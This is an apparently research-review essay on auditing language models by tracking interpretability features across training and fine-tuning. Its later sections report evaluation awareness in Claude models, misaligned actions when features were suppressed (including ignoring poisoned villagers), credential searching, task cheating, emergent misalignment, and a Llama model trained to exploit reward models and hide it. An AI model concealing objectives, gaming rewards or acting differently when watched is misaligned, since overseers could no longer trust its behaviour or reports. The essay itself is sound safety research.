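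The argument from checking also applies only to the concepts that a scan finds. If the SAE never learned a feature for a subject, or the provider removed it, the scan produces no hypothesis to check. A missed concept leaves a researcher studying headlines with a less complete list, but it could be the one dangerous subject that a safety auditor needed to find.

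## Following counts through training

An earlier copy of the same model is often a good reference model for an auditor. Developers save checkpoints throughout training, so someone with access to them could count the weapons features in each and see when the number rises. Two checkpoints share a design, a tokenizer and most of their training history, which removes many of the differences that make two companies' models hard to compare. But the weights change between checkpoints, and so do the features that an SAE finds, so a rise in the count means little unless a feature at one checkpoint is the same kind of unit as a feature at the next.

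### What a change in the count consists of

Suppose that a domain count rises from 120 to 150 between two checkpoints. If the auditor can tell which features correspond, the change breaks down into four parts:

$$C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}} = (B - D) + (I - O)$$

$B$ is the number of births, meaning domain features at the later checkpoint with no counterpart at the earlier one. $D$ is the number of deaths, meaning domain features that have disappeared. $I$ and $O$ are the numbers of features present at both checkpoints whose new descriptions moved them into and out of the domain, respectively. With 70 births, 55 deaths, 25 features relabelled in and 10 relabelled out, the change is (70 − 55) + (25 − 10) = 15 + 15 = 30. Half of the net rise comes from relabelled features that were present at both checkpoints.

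The total also doesn't show how much the list has changed. Only 55 of the original 120 features are still in the domain, and 95 of the final 150 are new to it.

A feature's description can change because the feature now responds to something else, or because the labeller described the same behaviour in other words. If the labeller's errors are random and the procedure stays the same, they should move about as many features into a domain as out of it. Among 35 relabelled features, a split as uneven as 25 in and 10 out would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the cause is probably systematic, such as learning or an update to the labeller. The auditor can distinguish between these by using the later labeller to describe the earlier checkpoint's features again. If that moves 20 features into the domain and 8 out, the change in labeller accounts for 12 of the net gain of 15.

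The breakdown also depends on how the auditor decides that two features are the same. If the auditor misses a match, a surviving domain feature appears as one death and one birth. A false match hides a death and a birth. For example, if a feature for poultry farming dies and the auditor matches it to a new feature for weaponised bird flu, the birth looks like relabelling. These mistakes don't change the total, but they change the explanation for it.

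There are four main ways to keep the units comparable, and each tends to produce its own kind of false change.

| Approach | What stays the same | Typical false change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | SAE settings and text | Births and deaths from missed matches |
| One crosscoder for all checkpoints | The list of features and their descriptions | Births and deaths when a feature's strength crosses a threshold |
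| One fixed dictionary | The features' directions and descriptions | Births when an existing feature turns towards the dictionary's direction |
| The model's own neurons | The units themselves | Relabelling, since neurons are never born and never die |

### Separate SAEs, matched afterwards

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a separate SAE on each of four layers at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000), for a total of 28 SAEs per model.

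To compare neighbouring checkpoints, they ran both on the same 20,000 tokens and computed the correlation between the activations of each earlier feature and each later one. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and kept only the pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. Matched features count as stable, and unmatched ones count as births or deaths. *Sparse features through time*, a forum project on the smaller Pythia-70M, also reported that features from separately trained SAEs can be matched across checkpoints.

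In both models, the number of births per training step fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training and roughly another tenfold over the rest. This suggests that a model's features form very early and then settle, but the spacing of the checkpoints may explain part of the fall. If retraining the SAE made 1,000 features look new in every comparison, whatever the model had learned, the rate would be 1 birth per step over the first 1,000 steps and 0.025 per step over an interval of 40,000 steps. The rate would then fall 40-fold even if the model kept learning features at the same pace. The reported fall is about 400-fold overall, so spacing cannot explain all of it.

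Retraining produces many false births and deaths because the features depend on the SAE's random seed. At the 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia-160M, about 70 of the 120 domain features in the example would seem to die, and a similar number would seem to be born, even if the model had not changed. The 55 deaths and 70 births would then not be evidence of change. An auditor should train a second SAE with a different seed on one of the checkpoints and report the births and deaths between the two SAEs as a baseline.

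One-to-one matching also produces false births when features split. If a broad feature for disease outbreaks splits into two narrower ones, only one of them can be matched to the original, so the other is counted as new. Because the dictionary has a fixed width, when nearly all its features are in use, one domain can gain features only if others lose them. A model that learned more about every subject equally might therefore show no rise in any domain.

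For rare domains, a more basic obstacle is the threshold for counting a feature as alive. Stecher and colleagues require a feature to fire on at least 0.5% of samples, or 100 of the 20,000 tokens. A genuine weapons feature might fire on 0.001% of tokens, so it would probably not fire in the sample at all. Even the Llama feature with two descriptions on Neuronpedia, at 0.462%, would fall just below the threshold.

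The threshold also excludes most of the dictionary. These SAEs allow at most 32 active features per token, so no more than 32/0.005 = 6,400 features can each fire on 0.5% of tokens. The dictionaries for Pythia-160M have about 49,000 features, so at least 87% of them cannot count as alive. The threshold makes sense for Stecher and colleagues because they wanted to find the features central to the model, and a correlation based on two or three activations would be nearly worthless. An auditor of a rare domain would need a lower threshold and a far larger sample, with many passages about the domain.

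Narrow features also rarely survived. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features of Pythia-160M at step 1,000 by how widely their firing was spread. In the broadest quarter, 43% lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% in the narrowest. Some narrow features may have survived in the model without a match, but either way a domain of narrow features will show heavy turnover.

The features that lasted longest were important to the model. Switching off 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M raised its prediction error by 0.90 nats, whereas switching off 52 narrow features with similar firing rates barely changed it. However, most of that effect came from low-level features that track the boundaries between bytes of text, not from features with a recognisable subject. Persistence is therefore a poor sign that a model has useful knowledge of a domain.

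### One crosscoder for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Let $x^t$ be the activations of checkpoint $t$ on a token. The crosscoder reads that token's activations from every checkpoint, computes one shared list of feature strengths $f$, and rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{t} W^{t}_{enc}\, x^{t} + b_{enc}\right) \qquad\quad \hat{x}^{t} = W^{t}_{dec}\, f + b^{t}_{dec}$$

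Each feature keeps the same number at every checkpoint, but the decoder vector that gives its direction can change. At checkpoints where the feature does not help reconstruct the activations, the sparsity penalty shrinks this vector almost to zero. The vector's length, called the decoder norm, therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, and treated a feature as present wherever its decoder norm was above 0.3. With their rule, the domain count at checkpoint $t$ would be

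$$C_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \; \mathbf{1}\left[\, \lVert W^{t}_{dec,i} \rVert > 0.3 \,\right]$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the sorter accepts feature $i$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds. The labeller describes each feature once, so nothing can be relabelled, and any mistake in a description applies equally at every checkpoint.

The decoder norm seems to be a reasonable measure of a feature's presence. Ge and colleagues trained linear probes on each checkpoint to predict when a given feature would be active. The probe's error tended to be lower when the decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87. The crosscoder also reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

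Most features began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and then stayed present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. They were much more stable than the features in the matched SAEs, perhaps because a failed match cannot make them disappear. Another group was present in the random starting weights and gradually faded.

More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31, across 100 features whose complexity a language model scored). If weapons features are more complex than food safety features, the weapons count will therefore tend to rise later in any training run. Harmless comparison domains should therefore match the sensitive one in complexity as well as size.

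The count still depends on the threshold. A feature whose norm rises from 0.28 to 0.31 counts as a birth, and thirty such features would raise the count by 30 with hardly any change in the model. Ge and colleagues found that some features appear abruptly and others gradually, so the auditor should check whether the rise persists at other thresholds. They also found that very active features occasionally split, with the crosscoder using separate features at different checkpoints for what looked like one concept.

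A single description can also mislead when it covers all of training. Because the shared strengths draw on every checkpoint, the final model can determine when a weapons feature is active. An early checkpoint that represented only disease in general might still get a sizeable decoder norm for that feature, since its disease direction helps rebuild passages about anthrax weapons. An auditor relying on the count would then date the weapons knowledge too early. To catch this error, the auditor could test whether a probe on the early checkpoint can separate weapons passages from ordinary medical ones.

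Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, using Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm shows where a feature belongs:

$$\mathrm{RelDec}_i = \frac{\lVert W^{2}_{dec,i} \rVert}{\lVert W^{1}_{dec,i} \rVert + \lVert W^{2}_{dec,i} \rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the feature belongs to the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it belongs to the later one. If the norms are 0.2 and 0.6, the value is 0.75.

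They also replaced the norms with each feature's estimated effect on a grammar task, to find out when the model relies on that feature. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the word "woman" had 55% of its total effect at 1 billion training tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. A count based on presence would miss such a dip and recovery. Overall, more abstract features, such as one for prepositions, replaced detectors for particular word fragments. New features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off, so a higher count does not necessarily mean the model has become more capable.

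Crosscoders become harder to use as the checkpoints get further apart or more numerous. Bayazit and colleagues found more dead features when the checkpoints differed more in their amount of training, which leaves fewer features to describe the model. A crosscoder for three checkpoints took roughly 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, twice as long as a crosscoder for two checkpoints. Ge and colleagues report that the memory and computation required grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

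An auditor who follows a model during training also needs a new crosscoder, with a new list of features, for every checkpoint. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *Learning to Read Out*. They fitted a similar dictionary to the weights of the readout, the part of the model that turns its last activations into a score for each possible next token. By interpolating between neighbouring checkpoints, they could rebuild eight checkpoints they had left out when fitting the dictionary almost as accurately as the ones they had included. However, interpolation only works between known checkpoints, so it doesn't help an auditor of a live run with the next one.

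Their results also make it harder to date when a model learned something. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gave "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word. When the researchers passed the same activations through the finished model's readout, "are" became the more probable word. The early activations already encoded that the subject was plural, but the early readout could not express it. Near the start of training, a feature count could therefore rise before any behavioural test improves, without either measurement being wrong.

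### One fixed dictionary

An auditor can save work by training one SAE, usually on the final checkpoint, describing its features once, and applying it to all the earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the auditor counts the domain features that respond to the same passages as they do at the end of training. Because there is only one dictionary, the auditor doesn't have to match features between dictionaries or relabel them.

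Features' directions can change during training, which makes the features hard to count at earlier checkpoints. Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, and Stecher and colleagues found a similar pattern in their persistent features. At step 1,000, these features already fired on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions bore little relation to the final ones. A dictionary from the final checkpoint detects features by their final directions, so it can miss a feature at an earlier checkpoint even if that feature already fires on much the same tokens.

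This biases the count upwards over time. Suppose a model has 100 features in a domain at both checkpoints, but the final dictionary detects only 60 of them at the earlier checkpoint because the other 40 have since turned too far. The count will seem to rise from 60 to 100 although the model has learned nothing new. The final dictionary also lacks features that existed only early on, so counts made with it don't show that they disappeared. A dictionary from the early checkpoint has the opposite bias, so a rise that appears with both dictionaries is much better evidence than a rise with the final one alone.

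He and colleagues tested this approach on the readout weights of Pythia-160M. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint reconstructed that checkpoint well but failed on early ones. Separate SAEs for each of the 32 checkpoints reconstructed them all, but used 11–14% of their features at a time. The shared dictionary was nearly as accurate and used only 1.9–3.5%. These results are about weights, not activations, but they agree with Ge and colleagues' findings about directions.

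In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) combined a fixed dictionary with separate ones. They took a feature from one checkpoint of an image model and used two methods to score how well its responses to a set of images agreed with those at another checkpoint. The first method applied the original SAE to the other checkpoint, where a low score could mean that the feature had disappeared, changed direction or split. The second looked for the best match in a new SAE, where a low score could mean that the feature had disappeared or that one of the SAEs had failed to learn it. They kept the higher score, so a feature appeared to have disappeared only if both scores were low.

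This is a sensible way to reduce false deaths, but it increases the risk of false survival, because the best of many thousands of possible matches will look fairly good by chance. The wider the dictionary, the better that chance match will tend to look.

Järve and colleagues also found that features migrate between layers, mostly early in training and more often towards earlier layers. Most of the language-model dictionaries available to auditors cover one layer each. If ten weapons features moved from layer 16 to layer 12, an audit of layer 16 would count them as lost even though the model still had them. A fall in the count is convincing evidence of loss only if the features have not appeared in nearby layers.

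### The model's own neurons

Counting neurons seems to solve the problem, since their number never changes and the auditor doesn't need an SAE. The count for a label can then change only when neurons are relabelled, so the auditor needs to know how often neurons really change what they respond to.

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) described the neurons of an image model as it learned to classify scenes over 40 epochs (passes through the training data). They categorised each description as material, texture, colour, part, object or scene. After one epoch, the neurons mostly responded to lines, patterns and textures, and none of the described neurons were in the object or scene categories. Neurons in those two categories appeared later, mainly in the deepest layer examined. Two other labellers showed the same trend, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one labeller.

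They also proposed a measure of how well the neurons cover a list of concepts, called anchors. An embedding model gives each anchor $a_i$ a position $f(a_i)$. Each neuron $j$ gets a position $u_j$, which is an average of the positions of all the concept words, weighted by how well each word fits the neuron. The anchor distance is the average distance from each anchor to its nearest neuron:

$$d_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{A}|} \min_{j} \lVert u_j - f(a_i) \rVert_2$$

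A lower value means better coverage. The well-trained network scored 0.38, while a network trained with far too high a learning rate scored 0.47 because its neurons stayed clustered instead of spreading out to different concepts.

Like the similarity score in SemanticLens, anchor distance ignores duplicates, so it is better than a count for checking whether something is present. An auditor could use a list of pathogens as the anchors and watch the distance fall during training. But the published comparison was an easy test, because the badly trained network was only 3% accurate and its accuracy alone showed that something was wrong. The test also compared only two networks, which can't show how small a difference the measure can detect.

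In another experiment, Khan and colleagues showed that descriptions can change without further learning. They removed some of a trained network's weights and reset the rest to their starting values. The percentage of neurons with a clear concept went up, even though training now affected the network only through the choice of which weights to remove.

Individual units can change their subject completely during training. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP whose output units are sparse, so that each can be read much like an SAE feature. They recorded the words and pictures that most activated each of its 55,296 units at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. Unit 40397 responded most strongly at first to "goatee", later to "Ryan Gosling" and finally to "David Beckham". Unit 10884 went from eye makeup to conjunctivitis. An auditor counting medical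 units would have correctly recorded unit 10884 as relabelled into the domain, because the unit itself had changed as well as its description.

Qin and colleagues picked these cases because they were striking, and did not settle whether such changes reflect new knowledge or noise. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) measured how common change is in OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 neurons. The study covered 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop. For each construct, Wilam took the 5% of neurons that responded to it most, called them its carriers, and followed them across 35 checkpoints, from 4 billion to 2 trillion training tokens.

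Wilam had predicted that the carriers would eventually settle, but this did not happen for any of the 169 constructs. Sixteen constructs have positions where the grammar largely determines the next token, and the model's accuracy there had mostly stopped improving after the first 4% of training. Only 14% of the neurons that carried these constructs at that point were still carriers at the end. Removing the old carriers from the finished model was not clearly more harmful than removing random neurons. Removing the current ones raised the prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing a random set.

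A description that was right for a neuron early in training may therefore be wrong later, even when the model's behaviour has not changed. The auditor has to relabel the neurons at every checkpoint, and each relabelling introduces new errors.

The turnover followed some pattern. Of the neurons that left a construct's carriers, 57% came back later, compared with 17% of similar neurons that had also been outside the set. Wilam interprets this as the model using a changing selection from a lasting pool of suitable neurons. As in Network Dissection, a domain's total might therefore stay fairly steady while individual neurons change. But the study can't confirm this, because it always takes the top 5% of neurons, which fixes the set's size in advance.

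### A noise unit for the reading

Some of the turnover that Wilam saw was measurement error. At around 84 billion tokens, about 35% of a construct's carriers seemed to leave over 1,000 training steps. But two sets of prompts gave different results for 16% of the carriers even at a single checkpoint, so the real change was closer to 19%.

The method comes from a companion paper, *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026), which tries to make reading neurons a proper measurement. A program writes 720 prompts that contain a construct in its normal role, such as `for` starting a loop, and another 720 that contain the same word in a different role, such as inside a comment. Names, length and surrounding code vary at the rates found in real Python files. For each neuron, the profile gives the difference between its average activations on the two groups of prompts, in units of that neuron's usual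 variation on ordinary code.

The program then does all of this again with newly drawn surroundings, which gives a second profile. The distance between the two is the noise unit:

$$d = \sqrt{2\,(1 - \cos)}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two profiles. It was 0.986 for a typical construct, so one noise unit is about 0.17. Any difference between two checkpoints can then be stated as a multiple of this unit.

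Nine checks determine whether and how researchers can use the method on a given model. If either of two critical checks fails, researchers should not read the profiles at all. The other seven limit the claims researchers can make.

| Check | Result for the final checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Gate: does the profile exceed what shuffled labels produce? | Yes, by a factor of 10.7 |
| Gate: does it exceed the difference between two halves of one group? | Yes, by a factor of 12.8 |
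| Do two draws of the prompts agree? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| How many prompts are enough? | A median of 56 out of 720 |
| Does the length of the prompt matter? | Clearly for 8 of 31 constructs |
| Does the mix of surroundings matter? | Yes, by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the error bars wide enough? | Not for 33 of 188 constructs |
| Do both groups contain the same neighbouring constructs? | No, for all 8 constructs tested |
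| Does the minimum allowed for a neuron's usual variation matter? | Hardly, at most 0.035 noise units |

Changing the proportions of different kinds of prompt moved the profile more than twice as far as drawing new prompts of the same kinds, which is the most relevant result for a domain count. A noise unit is therefore valid only for the mix of text that produced it, and two auditors with different corpora could each report small errors and still disagree.

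Wilam also gives the smallest change the method can detect. Between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the typical profile moved by 8.6 noise units early on and by 3.6 at around 84 billion tokens. Only one construct moved by less than one unit, in two comparisons. The method can therefore date nearly every change to within 1,000 steps, a limit set only by the spacing of the checkpoints.

Linear probes could not track these changes because they were already almost perfectly accurate at the first trained checkpoint. Their median accuracy in telling the two groups of prompts apart was 0.998 at that checkpoint and 0.999 at the last.

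Wilam found and corrected two mistakes that are especially relevant to auditors. One came from the unit of measurement. Over the course of training, the size of the response rose for 144 of the 169 constructs when measured in units of each neuron's usual variation, but fell for 148 of them in raw units. The apparent rise occurred because the neurons' usual variation was itself shrinking. A domain share can mislead in the same way if the number of described features changes during training.

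The noise unit was also too small to use for error bars, because both draws of prompts used the same eight basic sentence patterns for each construct. Resampling the patterns as well as the prompts fixed this.

The method is limited as an audit tool. It covers only constructs that someone has named, has so far been run on only one model and one programming language, and produces a profile rather than a count. To apply it to biological weapons, an auditor would need passages in which "anthrax" means a weapon and matching passages in which it means a cattle disease or a heavy metal band, and no parser sorts English sentences by role as reliably as parsers sort Python code.

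The idea of a noise unit transfers more easily. An auditor could draw two corpora from the same source, describe the features of one checkpoint with each, and compare the counts. If the counts are 118 and 126, a later rise of 5 is within the noise, but a rise of 30 needs explaining. The auditor should also retrain the SAE between the two counts, or their difference will be too small for the same reason that Wilam's was.

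Wilam's study of drift also shows how to support a claim that nothing changed. Before concluding that no construct settles, Wilam added artificial settling to the real data and checked whether the analysis detected it. The analysis detected at least 99% of abrupt cases and raised no false alarms in 338 tries. It detected no gradual settling that began at 1 trillion tokens or later, so the conclusion doesn't cover those cases. An auditor reporting a flat weapons count could run the same test by marking 20 arbitrary features as weapons features in the later checkpoints and rerunning the analysis. If the result is still no change, the flat count can't rule out a rise of 20.

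## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining, so it changes the model less, and one dictionary can often describe both versions. Comparing the internals of two related models is called model diffing. Researchers who use labelled features for this usually run both versions on the same prompts and measure how much more strongly each feature fires in the later one, rather than counting features.

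### Strength and number

Suppose a set of prompts contains $T$ tokens. The average activation of feature $i$, and its growth between the two versions, are

$$\bar{f}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t) \qquad\quad g_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

Fine-tuning can make the features in a domain fire much more strongly without changing how many are counted. If an auditor applies one dictionary with 40 weapons features to a model before and after safety training, the count is 40 both times, but the training might make several of those features fire twice as strongly on requests about pathogens.

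The count can also rise without any growth in activation. Suppose fine-tuning on virology papers teaches a model new concepts, and a dictionary trained afterwards has ten more virology features. If the fixed prompts are all about accounting fraud, none of the ten fires, so their growth is zero. Splitting can also raise the count. If one feature with an average activation of 0.6 splits into three with 0.2 each, the count triples but the total activation stays the same.

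The average also doesn't show whether a feature fires more often or more strongly, because it is the product of the firing rate and the typical strength when the feature is active. A feature that fires on 2% of tokens at a strength of 5 averages 0.10. It would average 0.20 if it fired on 4% of tokens at the same strength, or on the same 2% at a strength of 10. In the first case the model applies the concept to more of the text, and in the second it only responds more strongly to the same words.

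Ranking features by absolute growth favours those that were already strong. A rise from 1.0 to 1.2 outranks a rise from 0.01 to 0.05, although the second is fivefold. Features for rare subjects could therefore grow a lot in relative terms without coming near the top of the list.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The best-known use of this statistic is in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's September 2025 report on its tests of the model. It describes what the company believed to be the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before release. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint from post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. They checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints, then used it to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. The features' index numbers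 run past one million, so the dictionary was very large.

The comparison used eight sets of prompts. Four tempted the model to misbehave, through synthetic honeypots (invented scenarios with an opportunity to do something wrong) and prompts involving blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes. Two others asked for the model's opinions and tested whether it flattered users. The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, served mainly as controls.

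The table shows where five features ranked by growth on each of the four sets of temptations. A dash means the feature was outside the top ten.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
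| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Anthropic interpreted the first four as signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises when someone is testing it. None of the five was in the top ten for the flattery prompts or the chat questions. Activations hardly changed on pretraining documents, and the large changes on chat questions were mostly in features for conversation format, such as the colon after a speaker's name. The controls therefore rule out a general increase in these features' activations.

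No label in the top ten for any of the four temptation sets mentions tests or evaluations. Sorting labels by the keyword "evaluation" would have found nothing, and even a looser sort would have added only a handful of features to a count out of a million. People recognised the pattern because they read a short list of features and the passages behind them, and knew that the model had begun to say more often that it was being tested. People had also written the labels for all five features in the table, replacing automatic ones or adding their own. The sexual-roleplay feature grew most of all on the financial-crimes prompts, which is hard to explain as evaluation awareness unless the feature stands for role-play in general.

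The honeypot result is the most informative because the researchers measured activations only on the prompts. On the other temptation sets, they included the model's responses, so a feature's activation could have grown just because the model was writing about being tested. But the honeypots closely resembled training scenarios, so the growth might partly reflect familiarity with that kind of text.

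Sonnet 4.5 also illustrates growth without new ability. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was not especially good at recognising evaluations when asked to, compared with earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the ability may have been present near the start of post-training and that the increase was in its salience.

### Turning the features down

The researchers tested whether these features affected behaviour by inhibiting them, or pushing the activations in the opposite direction at every token. They tested the four features, six others related to fiction, fate and simulation, and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and its "real" counterpart.

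On 100 honeypot prompts, the unmodified model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. Inhibiting some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of cases and usually in 5% or fewer. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of cases without any intervention.

With only 100 prompts, a difference of five misaligned actions to none would not be significant on its own (p ≈ 0.06). The stronger evidence is that the researchers pushed ten random features equally hard and saw no misaligned actions. That would cover 1,000 responses if they tested each feature on all 100 prompts.

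The effect depended heavily on the scenario. Inhibition raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few on 50 research-sabotage prompts, but the number stayed at zero on the financial-crimes prompts. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, inhibiting "fake or suspicious content" had one of the strongest effects. In one such conversation, Claude managed a mine that was polluting villages' water. Normally it identified the scenario as a test and declined to take part. With the feature inhibited, it kept maximising production even after a clinic reported patients with acute poisoning.

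The feature's label also fits another explanation of that result. The feature promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as "fake", so inhibiting it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing instead of less aware of being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions may mix evaluation awareness with alignment. The contrasting prompts partly guard against this because they mention neither good nor bad behaviour, and inhibiting some of those directions also led to misaligned actions.

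Even so, the features were poor at predicting individual outcomes. The researchers sampled the earlier checkpoint ten times on each of the 100 honeypot prompts, because the final model produced too few responses that didn't mention testing. Across these 1,000 responses, the features' activations modestly separated those that mentioned testing from those that didn't. Among responses that didn't mention it, the activations predicted misaligned actions weakly, though better than chance.

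Measuring activations on the prompts alone made the predictions even weaker, partly because a prompt-only score is the same for all ten responses and can't explain why some of them misbehave. Even so, the weak predictions are a reason not to use feature growth as a risk score. A feature can grow during training and change behaviour when suppressed, yet account for little of the natural variation in the model's behaviour.

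### Repeats in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the ranking for Claude Opus 4.5. The feature labelled "narrative storytelling prose" had the second-largest growth on the blackmail prompts and on a set called Framing for Crimes, and the eighth-largest on research sabotage. The company suggested that the model might increasingly be treating the scenarios as low-stakes stories, but called the significance unclear. For Sonnet 4.5, it had treated a feature for fictional content as a sign of evaluation awareness. A count of evaluation-awareness features would depend on whether the storytelling feature is sorted into the same domain.

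The researchers also tracked a hand-picked set of features through part of Opus 4.5's training and saw no substantial rise in those for evaluation awareness or deception. The behavioural results were consistent with this. In the UK institute's tests without reasoning, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found no particularly concerning pattern. Features for factual accuracy and uncertainty grew on honesty tests, and features for AIs in science fiction weakened on the misalignment prompts. Yet a different method, which uses a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, found very high rates of unspoken evaluation awareness on the blackmail scenarios. The two results are compatible because the ranking measures growth. A concept that was already strong at the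 earlier checkpoint can remain strong without appearing in the ranking.

The most serious difficulty emerged when Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, had become more common during Claude Mythos Preview's post-training. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, and the researchers found no clear correlation between that effect and how much the feature's activation had shifted. A simple text search of the training data was sometimes more useful, because it found examples that had directly rewarded the misbehaviour.

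Another experiment on an early version of that model shows why the direction of a change in a feature can mislead. In one session the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered it. Amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model identified it as dangerous and refused. If such a feature becomes more active during training, the auditor can't tell from that alone whether the model has become more dangerous or more careful.

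By June 2026 Anthropic was measuring evaluation awareness more directly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes probes built from contrasting prompts and a follow-up question that asks the model how likely it is that the conversation was a test. Both measures could distinguish fully invented scenarios from real use, but they gave conflicting results on more realistic ones. Feature ranking had helped to find the concept, after which probes could track it without a feature dictionary.

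### A control for fine-tuning itself

Control prompts can show that a feature grew only on certain text, but not which part of the training made it grow. To find that out, the auditor needs a second model that went through similar training without the suspected part.

Work on emergent misalignment shows how much this matters. The term refers to models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Researchers fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on bad medical advice. They averaged each model's activations just before it began to answer, both before and after the fine-tuning, and compared the difference with the direction of every feature in a dictionary of 131,072:

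$$s_i = \cos\left(\bar{a}_{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_{\text{before}},\; W^{dec}_i\right)$$

The researchers looked at the 200 features with the highest scores in one layer and picked ten for each model that seemed related to misalignment. One responded to prompts asking a chatbot to play an evil character, and others to psychological manipulation, sadism and fictional villains. Switching off the ten features significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to medicine, though not to zero.

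The researchers also fine-tuned the models on good medical advice, and many of the same misalignment features grew. They generally grew less than after bad advice, but still enough to surprise the researchers. An auditor who looked only at the models trained on bad advice could therefore overestimate how much the bad advice had strengthened these features. If a villain feature grows by 0.30 after bad advice and by 0.18 after good advice, only the difference of 0.12 can be attributed to the advice being bad.

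One tentative explanation is that chat training suppresses these features and almost any further training partly reverses the suppression. The top features were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, so differences between runs are unlikely to explain the result.

This control checks whether all fine-tuning tends to release villain features in particular. The harmless comparison domains used in difference-in-differences, plant diseases and food safety, can correct for a general rise in activations but not for that tendency.

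The Sonnet 4.5 audit had no control of this kind. A suitable control would have been a model given the same post-training without the honeypot-like scenarios, which would be expensive to produce at that scale. The closest comparison is Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios and showed no substantial rise in the evaluation-awareness features that the company monitored. This is consistent with the scenarios having caused the growth in Sonnet 4.5, but the two models differed in too many other ways to be sure.

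### Separating new features from old ones

The original model can serve as another kind of control. A 2026 analysis by an independent researcher used this control to study a public test model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models (the models that score answers during training) and to hide this. Each of the 3,573 prompts in the data had one response that concealed this objective and one that confessed it. The researcher averaged the model's activations over each response and used an SAE with 65,536 features to compare the two sets of responses.

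The researcher found 43 features that were significantly more active on concealing responses, after correcting for the number of features tested. The deceptive training may not have caused these differences, because the two kinds of response also differ in wording. The researcher therefore ran the same text through the original Llama, which had not had the added training. The table shows how much more active four of the features were on concealing responses.

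| Feature | Test model | Original Llama | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 | Trained in |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 | Strongly amplified |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 | Partly amplified |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 | Already present |

Feature 53054 had the largest difference in the test model, but half of that difference was already present in the original model. The feature tends to fire on responses that praise the question and then change the subject, a pattern that any model might represent. Feature 57634 responded more strongly in the original than in the test model. It did not pass the correction, but it shows how an auditor who looked only at the test model could mistake a property of the text for a result of training.

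The total of 43 is less reliable than the comparison. One feature published as passing has a p-value of about $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, above the threshold of $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. The SAE also received activations averaged over the whole response, although SAEs are trained on single tokens, so features that fired only briefly may have been missed. When the researcher included the rest of each conversation in the average, the effect vanished. Nobody switched the features on or off, so it is unknown whether any of them helps the model conceal its objective.

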